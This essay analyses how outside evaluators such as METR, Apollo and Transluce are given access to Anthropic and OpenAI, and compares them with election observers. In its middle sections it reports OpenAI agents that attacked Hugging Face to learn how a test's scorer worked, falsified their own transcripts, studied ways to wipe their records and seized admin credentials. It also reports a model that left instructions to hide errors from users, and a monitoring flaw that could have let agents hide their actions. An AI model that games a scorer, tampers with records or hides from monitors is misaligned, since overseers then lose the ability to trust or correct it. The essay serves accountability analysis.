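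From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. By this indicator, the public statement that acceleration was "less than two" was true by a margin of 0.03. METR reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Finding this discrepancy required access to both versions, and disclosing it required the right to publish a comparison. Neither a closer reading of the public report nor testing of the finished models would have revealed it.

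The shorter report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), applies the same data to Anthropic's argument about safety. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had by then crossed its own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues', went further after comparing their findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

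A company that crosses its own threshold ought to act, but METR can only point this out. Anthropic interprets the policy and decides what to do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said on the day of METR's reports that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. After METR's findings, Anthropic would need a good argument to claim that it was comfortably below the threshold.

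### The missing evidence

METR wrote at the top of the main report that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A year earlier, METR had found the redactions Anthropic made to its own risk report small and reasonable. This time the company had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, and it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

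The redactions affected two of the things readers would most want to know. According to KSL, METR could not explain its more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and Mowshowitz complained that the analysis of bottlenecks was missing too. METR reported no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in the conclusion. The public can't see the reasons for the conclusion or for METR's doubts about it.

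Evaluators can more easily stand in for the public when the evidence is clear, because most experts would then read it the same way and it matters less which of them sees it. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Other experts might well have read it differently. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

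Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called it a trade-off, thought Anthropic had made the right call and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

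The argument about a roadmap is serious, because if Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, publishing the method would work against slowing the industry down. But Anthropic would want to keep the same details secret even if safety were not a concern, so outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. Brinsa points out that METR only recorded the company's reasoning and did not endorse it. The argument is also only a reason not to publish the details. Anthropic could still show the unredacted report to another evaluator, or to a government, and let them say whether they would have reached METR's conclusions.

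### Nothing yet from the embedded team

The November reports came from an older project than the arrangement Anthropic announced in October. McCandlish wrote that the work "began well before and is separate from" the embedded evaluators in Amodei's pledge. Anthropic had started it with METR earlier in the year because it expected faster progress. The two overlapped for at least two weeks, and both gave METR deep access. Anthropic could redact anything non-public in the older project, but under the October terms it has promised to redact only on narrow grounds.

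It is uncertain whether that promise would have kept the missing evidence in the November report. The list includes details of model architecture, a category that a company could stretch to cover a good deal of research. CNA's account introduces the list with "such as", so it may be incomplete. Anthropic also regards computing and training data as commercially sensitive. The promise will be tested when METR's embedded team wants to publish something about training that Anthropic would rather keep private.

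As of November 23, METR's list of updates included nothing identified as the work of the embedded team. The list is not quite complete, since it lacks the main report of November 5. Five weeks is also a short time for six people to get to know a company and write about it.

Anthropic has already cited METR's work when discussing evaluators. When it announced the October arrangement, it mentioned having worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports over the past year, but not that METR had found the evidence in one of those reports inadequate. McCandlish called the November report "a good illustration of why we think evaluators are a good idea". He has a point, since a company that lets such a report appear takes some risk with its reputation. Still, within a day, a finding that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration became an argument for its approach to oversight. McCandlish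 at least mentioned the redactions in the same post, so his readers learned of the main weakness.

### Six people, and whom they know

Several security specialists commented on the October arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it, but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access brings. In audits of large computer systems, he has seen two auditors find real problems in the areas they had time to reach and leave the rest unexamined. He thinks Anthropic's comparison with banks weakens its case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners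 who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

The November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to examine one question with Anthropic's help and reach an uncertain answer. At that rate, six people working full time for a year could complete perhaps ten such studies. That would be a useful amount of scrutiny if they chose the questions well, but far too little to follow every training run, read every incident report and check every safety commitment. A year without an alarming report would therefore not show that there was nothing alarming to find.

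More staff would not help if the evaluators were too close to the company. The Straits Times reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It also planned to pay for its own part in the embedded work, whereas Anthropic pays Faculty directly.

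METR's reply addresses the most obvious conflict of interest but only part of the complaint. A donor who has invested in Anthropic could gain from its success without being an executive or employee. Financial accounts also don't record friendships or shared careers. The reply leaves out METR's free tokens and early access to models. These ties make METR look less independent, regardless of how its staff handle the evidence.

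The best evidence that METR is independent in fact is what it has published. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and in November it said that the company's public report had understated the acceleration. The November finding is a weaker test of independence than it seems, because Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what KSL describes as possibly the largest offering ever. News that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before will alarm people who worry about AI, but it could also attract investors. A harder test would be a finding that worries both groups, such as a serious incident that Anthropic had failed to disclose or a model that is less capable than the company claims.

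## OpenAI's outside investigators and embedded assessors

METR has also worked inside OpenAI, on terms that varied considerably between engagements. OpenAI explained why it invites outsiders in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It said outside tests can confirm its safety claims and catch things its staff miss, and it hoped they would "foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations and safeguards". Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and OpenAI asked METR to examine what they had done.

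### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skill of AI agents, which work on a task by themselves for long periods. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and many of them looked for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

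These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

On July 29 the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour.

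OpenAI also chose the period METR could examine, June 26 to July 13. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but METR could examine neither. The agreement also excluded questions that bear on whether such an attack could happen again: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and what the company planned to fix.

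The dates also weakened some of METR's answers. Towards the end of the period, agents obtained administrator credentials for the system that hosted their message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the record in the meantime, but it could not check because it had no transcripts from those last days.

METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because it kept telling the company that its data was incomplete.

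| Visit | Agent transcripts METR could read | Share of the relevant activity, by later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | About 30% |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | About 30% |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Just over 90% |

After the first visit, METR asked for much broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if the report could say what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, which was quicker. During the second visit, METR drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. It could find the agent that wrote the message in only three of those 15 cases. METR therefore warned in its next draft that it had probably seen only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample, got roughly 30%, and invited METR back to read a nearly complete set.

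METR had no power to demand those transcripts, but the public would have learned from its draft that they were missing. OpenAI may have found it easier to supply them than to explain their absence.

METR learned only on its third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command when the computer had run another. It found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, although every case it saw was a small test. If METR had published after the two planned days, it would have reported the attack without knowing that some of its evidence was false.

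METR still had less access than it thinks such an inquiry needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of one internal research model, which METR could not run. OpenAI had deactivated the model and said its own researchers could not use it either.

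The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of tokens. Although METR had avoided taking OpenAI's money, it had to rely on agents running on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the analysis. About 5% of the attackers had run on the same model. METR found that its agents made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' view of their own actions. It saw no case of the agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

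### Redactions, edits and future invitations

METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and it sent redactions three times in August. The two sides looked for wording that would tell readers where the cuts were. METR then stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

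The most visible redactions were to the agents' written reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of it, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers who have only a paraphrase can't judge for themselves whether an agent meant to deceive someone, and METR admitted that it did not always understand the original. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model. Other cuts concerned the crashes and resets that agents had studied to wipe their records, but METR thought those details unimportant for understanding the incident.

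Readers can see where most of these redactions are, but not the other changes METR made after OpenAI commented on its drafts. Those included corrections and edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Some probably improved the report, because OpenAI's staff knew the systems and METR had been there for less than a week. But many people read only the opening pages of a report like this, and emphasis and tone largely determine what they remember.

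METR disclosed in a footnote that it had worried other developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents if the inquiry went badly for OpenAI. It wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive claims.

The footnote is to METR's credit, but it is also a reason to trust the report slightly less. METR wanted to protect future investigations rather than its income. An evaluator can soften a report for a public-spirited reason as easily as for a selfish one, and may find the public-spirited reason harder to resist because it feels like responsibility. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about whether the next company would let it in.

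Even if METR toned the report down, the published findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined in, often after noting that it was outside their task. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that had thought of warning a human and found between three and six, none of which had tried to.

OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. In it, OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to "validate key findings". In the next sentence, it says that an assessment by METR and Redwood "informed its own analysis". This is accurate, but someone reading quickly could easily think that METR had validated OpenAI's account too. METR had not seen the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope.

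METR and Redwood had a second project inside OpenAI that summer, with much weaker publication rights. From July 21 to August 11, each sent one researcher to look for flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices the researchers used stayed in the building.

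OpenAI received a 61-page report from this exercise. The public got a broad summary on October 22, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. One of the flaws could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards it actually uses, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The exercise may well have made OpenAI safer, but it gave outsiders much less reason for confidence than the Hugging Face inquiry did, because they could not tell what had been left out of the summary and had to rely on OpenAI's claim about the patches.

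### Altman's pledge and three dismissals

On September 12, the day Amodei published his essay, Altman pledged that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. They would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

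Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the inquiry. He wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason given was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and he received nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in the post, which appears in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

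Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied. He called the stated reason a pretext and invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with any specific concerns. Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

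OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. On October 9 its research leaders said in a note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that the researchers had left out of their public letter. The leaders denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for doing so. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

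Both accounts connect the dismissals with contact between OpenAI's staff and an outside safety organisation, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was the real reason they were dismissed. Outsiders can't settle either point while OpenAI withholds the details. The company may have had a good case, since a serious leak would justify dismissal at almost any employer, and many employers would also refuse to discuss a dismissal in public.

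Whoever is right, the dismissals make an evaluator's work harder. During the Hugging Face inquiry, METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had compiled the data METR was using. In such conversations, people must decide quickly what they may say. An employee who knows that METR's main contact lost his job over his communication with METR, but doesn't know what he did wrong, will probably say less.

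The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership asking it to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between those researchers and OpenAI's staff. OpenAI replied on X that it agreed with their recommendations, KJZZ reported. Balesni and Korbak had feared that the company would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was one of the four organisations with which OpenAI announced agreements on November 16.

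### The four agreements

OpenAI calls its embedded evaluators "assessors". According to its announcement, they get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Three of the four organisations will examine OpenAI's models or the tests it runs on them and report their findings, while the fourth will mainly help OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, has the broadest task. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice. The blog thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

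- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert its controls.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

One good reason to check is OpenAI's disclosure that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions this episode and reports that Apollo will get the relevant code and datasets and the results of training runs, including the models' available reasoning and the rewards they earned. Apollo can also question checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

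Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. Within those limits, OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is useful but, as with Anthropic's redactions, outsiders could hardly tell why OpenAI had withheld something.

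Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. It can state its conclusions and list questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect what readers can check.

METR's agreement covers one training run, OpenAI's largest using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can question versions of the model saved during training, and read records of what the model did in training and testing and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Within the run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments.

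OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, quoted by thezvi, that METR had proposed "a broad survey of misalignment". METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. A single large run is a sensible place to look for new problems, but OpenAI chose the run, and METR cannot follow a problem into another one. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, broader than the summer's exercise, but have not settled its scope.

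Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and gaps of the tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training to see whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI will provide selected models, test results and its written arguments that its models are safe, and Transluce can talk to some of its researchers. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because a research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed something dangerous in a similar model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

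OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and give Transluce deeper access to the tests. Transluce would also learn how the results influence OpenAI's decisions to release a model. That would be an advance, because even an excellent test does little good if the company releases the model regardless of the results.

Goodfire will place researchers inside OpenAI to study what happens within models during training, so that OpenAI's staff can find and fix problems, and it will publish some of what it learns. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but outsiders might still wonder how critical Goodfire would be of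 a company that had considered paying so much for it.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as Accenture's embedded evaluators are supposed to do at Anthropic.

### When OpenAI will not confirm what an employee said

Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule about conversations. It works as follows:

1. Apollo talks to employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can suggest others. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.
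2. An employee tells Apollo something that it would like to publish. Apollo can't do so on the employee's word alone.
3. Apollo can ask OpenAI for a formal *attestation*, in which the company confirms the information. It can also try to establish the same fact independently, for example from records or its own tests.
4. If either attempt succeeds, Apollo can publish the information, subject to OpenAI's right to request redactions.
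5. If both fail, Apollo has to leave the information out. It may tell readers that OpenAI declined to give an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing a training run. If Apollo has the monitor's records for that week, it can find the gap and report it without OpenAI's confirmation. If the week falls outside the agreed period, Apollo may have only the engineer's account. OpenAI can then decline to confirm it, and the public will learn only that OpenAI declined to attest to something relevant to one of the four claims.

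One argument for the rule is that employees can misremember, repeat rumours or hold grudges, so a careful evaluator would want a second source anyway. The rule also lets Apollo disclose a refusal, whereas METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions to the summary of their monitoring exercise.

But the rule does the most harm when an event left no record, because that is when an employee's account is most valuable. OpenAI also has an interest in which claims it confirms. It may decline because a claim is false, because it is true and damaging, or because checking it would take too long, and readers won't know which. A refusal would be more informative if OpenAI routinely confirmed harmless statements. Apollo could help by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined, if its agreement allows this.

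The rule may also expose whoever spoke. OpenAI knows which employees it has approved, so a request to confirm a detail that only a few people know could suggest which of them disclosed it. After the October dismissals, an employee would have good reason to consider this risk before mentioning that someone switched off a monitor.

### Employee-like access

The assessors mostly can't ask OpenAI's staff what went wrong or read the messages staff sent each other about it, though an employee usually can. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal Slack, the staff messaging system, and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees at all. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". She asked people to imagine being an "employee"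 who may discuss the company's business only with approved colleagues.

The three researchers OpenAI had fired also objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants, and they regard it as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that during his last week at OpenAI, he watched outside auditors bargain with the company over small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already publicly promised the access. According to thezvi, nobody had a good answer.

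Some of the critics still welcomed the projects. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, called METR's task extremely narrow, but he thought the four collaborations were reasonable, and good if OpenAI treats them as a first step. thezvi praised OpenAI's choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced it to choose any. He was more troubled that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its promises under the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

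OpenAI says no established standards yet exist for embedded evaluation. It drew up its procedures with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, emphasised that assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. These are chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time".

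Ahmad has a point, because full access is not always what an evaluator needs most. Someone who wants to know whether training rewarded deception will learn more from the reward records than from a year of Slack messages. By that standard, Apollo and METR may have better material than many OpenAI employees see. Narrow access works well when the evaluator already knows what to look for, but badly for problems nobody has thought to ask about, which an evaluator with an employee's freedom would be much more likely to come across.

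A staged approach is also reasonable in principle. The Hugging Face inquiry grew in stages, and METR's second and third visits were far more productive than a single long visit might have been, because OpenAI had learned what data METR needed. But this experience weakens OpenAI's case for starting small in November. By then it had hosted METR and Redwood twice, for six days on the attack and three weeks on its monitoring system. Anthropic had meanwhile given six METR employees access close to that of its own risk teams, so OpenAI could hardly argue that nobody knew how to give outsiders such access.

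The November terms do not provide the employee-like access Altman promised, though they might still lead to it. But the stages OpenAI has described so far are mostly intentions. METR's second assessment and Transluce's return in 2027 both depend on agreements that OpenAI could let lapse without breaking a contract.

After announcing the agreements, OpenAI released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had changed over time. thezvi called the release "an excellent sign", but the data came from OpenAI, not an assessor. Even if the assessors had started on the day of the announcement, Transluce's six weeks would have lasted until the end of December and Apollo's four months until the middle of March 2027.

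## Election observers

Governments admitted outside election observers decades before AI developers admitted evaluators, so political scientists have had time to measure the results. An election observer is in much the same position as an evaluator inside an AI company. Foreign observers need an invitation and credentials from the government whose election they will judge. They can then watch voter registration, the campaign, the voting and the count, and they publish what they find. They cannot annul a vote; only the country's own courts or authorities can.

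A large foreign mission may have a few dozen observers who stay for weeks and several hundred who come only for the vote. It publishes a preliminary statement soon after polling day and a final report once the whole process is over. Local citizens' groups and political parties also observe elections.

### Why governments that cheat invite observers

In October 1958, the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista invited observers from the Organization of American States and the United Nations. Both refused, saying they lacked the "facilities to supervise elections". By 2006, international observers were monitoring more than 80% of the world's elections. In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, Hyde (2011) asks why even governments that intended to cheat began inviting observers, since a critical report could cost them foreign aid or help start an uprising.

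Her answer borrows from the economist George Akerlof's account of the market for used cars. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer a low price for both, and owners of good cars stop selling. An owner can escape this by sending a signal that would be expensive for the owner of a bad car to copy, such as a warranty. In the later 20th century, powerful states increasingly wanted to reward new democracies with aid, trade and recognition, but they couldn't easily tell which ones were sincere. Hyde argues that invitations to observers then spread in four steps:

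1. Leaders who planned clean elections invited observers, because they had little to fear from a report.
2. Other governments noticed that this brought rewards and copied it.
3. Foreign governments and organisations came to assume that any honest government with an uncertain reputation would invite observers.
4. A refusal now looked like an admission of fraud, so governments that planned to cheat invited observers too and tried to deceive them.

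The dilemma in Hyde's title is that a "pseudo-democrat" who invites observers may get caught cheating, while one who keeps them out immediately looks guilty. When Iran refused observers in 2009, politicians and newspapers in many countries treated the refusal as evidence that the government had stolen the election. Vladimir Putin, Robert Mugabe and Slobodan Milošević all sought reputable observers for elections that they manipulated. Established democracies could mostly do without observers because nobody doubted that their elections were real.

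Once governments that cheat also invite observers, outsiders learn very little from an invitation. Suppose half of all elections are clean, every clean one has observers, and observers attend 80% of elections overall. The chance that an election is clean is then 62.5% if the government invites observers, compared with 50% for all elections, and zero if it refuses them. Most of the information now comes from the observers' report. Hyde therefore counts the signal as complete only when a government both invites observers and receives their endorsement. A government can still benefit from the invitation alone if its citizens see foreigners at the polling stations but never hear what they reported.

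AI developers may go the same way, and a company that refuses evaluators would then look suspicious.

Judith Kelley, another political scientist, gives more credit for the spread of observers to campaigners who promoted observation as a democratic standard. Hyde replies that the campaigners mostly appeared after the Cold War, when the practice was already widespread. Before that, the organisations that might have promoted it were often reluctant. The United Nations turned down numerous invitations between the 1950s and 1990 because it considered monitoring an intrusion on sovereignty, and former US president Jimmy Carter also hesitated before he became a prominent observer. If campaigners had pressed governments into inviting observers from the start, even the early invitations would have been weak evidence of which governments were sincere.

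Hyde's theory also requires that observers hurt governments that cheat more than honest ones. Observers can do this by publishing criticism and by making fraud harder to commit while they are there.

### Less fraud in one place, more in another

Hyde used Armenia's 2003 presidential election as a natural experiment to measure this second effect. International observers could visit only some polling stations, and their assignments were approximately random. Without observers, the visited stations should therefore have had, on average, much the same results as the others.

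In the first round, the incumbent Robert Kocharian's vote share was about 6 points lower at polling stations with observers, according to a passage from Hyde's study quoted on the political science site Good Authority. He fell only 0.52 points short of winning outright, so Hyde concluded that the observers may have caused the runoff.

The effect is large, but fraud may not account for all of it. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* accepts that the near-random assignment strengthens the study, but warns that the gap might be an indirect effect of the observers' presence. For instance, voters might feel safer choosing the opposition when a foreigner is present. That would still be a good reason to send observers, but it would not show that they had prevented ballot stuffing.

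Party workers can also move their cheating to stations without observers. If they add ten fewer false votes at an observed station and ten more at an unobserved one, a researcher who compares the two finds a gap of twenty votes, although the observers have not reduced the total fraud. Hyde's comparison in Armenia could have overstated the observers' effect in this way.

In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), Ichino and Schündeln designed an experiment to detect such movement, working with domestic observers during Ghana's 2008 voter registration. Registration is a good place to look for fraud because a party that inflates the voter roll can have its supporters vote more than once, as Zimmerman and Young explain in *Spillover Effects of Observers in Ghana*.

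The researchers randomly chose which constituencies would get observers, and then which registration areas within those constituencies the observers would visit. They used the constituencies without observers to measure how fast the voter roll grew unobserved, and the unvisited areas in the other constituencies to check whether party agents had moved there to avoid observers.

The voter roll grew less in constituencies that had observers, so the observers did deter some irregularities. Within those constituencies, growth was about one-sixth smaller in the areas that observers visited than in the areas they did not. But some of the deterred registrations seem to have moved to nearby areas, so comparing neighbouring areas would overstate the observers' effect.

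A government can also change its method of cheating. In a 2012 article on whether monitoring can harm governance, Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno compared 144 countries between 1990 and 2007. They found that high-quality monitoring harmed the rule of law, administrative performance and press freedom. They attribute this to governments turning to courts, officials and the media when they can no longer stuff ballot boxes in front of foreign observers. This damage may last much longer than the damage from ballot stuffing.

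Their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Ghana, because nobody assigned observers to countries at random, and serious missions may go where institutions are already in trouble. Still, something similar seems to have happened in Armenia, where by the 2012 parliamentary election ballot stuffing inside polling stations had declined, while bribery and intimidation outside them had increased.

Observers don't stop all obvious fraud. The Economist's *Election Monitoring* (2017) cites Kelley's estimate that politicians cheat blatantly in around 17% of elections with observers.

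These findings are a reason to doubt that an evaluator with a narrow scope will achieve much. OpenAI knows which training run METR will examine, which gives it a good reason to be careful with that run but not with the next one.

### Whether citizens believe the verdict

The political scientists Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather ran a survey experiment after Tunisia's 2014 parliamentary election to test how observers' reports affect public opinion. They gave one group positive information from the reports, another group negative information, and a third group none. The group given positive information found the election more credible than the group given negative information, but neither differed significantly from the group given none.

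The effect was modest on average and strongest among voters of Ennahda, the main losing party. That is fairly encouraging, since an election keeps the peace only if the losers accept it. The finding also means a government has most to gain from observers' approval when its opponents doubt the result. But this was one survey in one new democracy, and people who have lived under rigged elections for decades may be harder to persuade.

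### Observers who approve

A government that fears criticism can look for more lenient observers. The Economist describes the Commonwealth of Independent States, which Russia sponsors, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, based in Beijing, as "pseudo-monitors" that readily endorse fraudulent elections. A government can also try to fill a respected mission with its friends, as Kazakhstan's embassy in Washington tried to do in 2007 with a mission from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

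EPDE (2025), a European network of groups that monitor elections, describes a newer method. Russia's election commission invited officials from other countries' election commissions to Moscow and St Petersburg, and increasingly seeks such guests from the Global South. EPDE accuses all who came of misusing their institutions' authority to lend legitimacy to fraudulent elections. Some may have done so unintentionally, thinking they were on an ordinary technical exchange, because the invitations often took that form.

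Daxecker and Schneider argue in *Who Invites Whom* that governments can benefit from the right mix of friendly and critical observer organisations. In Peru in 2000, all three observer missions agreed that the election had fallen short of international standards. Large protests followed, and President Alberto Fujimori eventually resigned and fled to Japan. If even one report had been favourable, he could have quoted it, and the opposition might have found it harder to organise around the criticism.

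Morrison, Savun and colleagues (2023) find in *Competing Verdicts* that conflicting verdicts make people less certain whether misconduct took place and whether observers are reliable. A friendly observer can therefore help a government without persuading anyone that the election was clean, as long as people conclude that observers always disagree. Ozkaraca and Pratt note in *Blaming the Refs* that incumbents accused of misconduct "do not passively accept criticism". They could respond by pointing to a friendlier mission. An AI developer with several evaluators could likewise quote the mildest of them.

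### The rules that observers wrote for themselves

In 2001 the UN's electoral assistance division and the National Democratic Institute, an American nonprofit, began work on common standards for observers, which became the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005). Its original endorsers included the OSCE's election office, the African Union and the Carter Center, which Jimmy Carter founded. International IDEA's *The Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* now counts 55 endorsers.

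Under the declaration, an organisation should not send a mission unless the host country agrees to certain conditions. The government must:

- invite observers early enough for them to study every important stage;
- give them access to the whole process and all election technology, without nondisclosure agreements about either;
- let them speak to officials, parties, journalists and anyone else with an interest in the election;
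- leave it to the mission to choose its members and decide how many it needs;
- let the mission publish its findings without interference;
- refrain from threatening or punishing anyone who gives it information.

Observer missions should not accept money or infrastructure from the government they observe, and they should disclose their funders on reasonable request. They should seek acceptance from all major political competitors. This last rule has no obvious counterpart in AI, because a developer has no opposition party whose consent would reassure the public.

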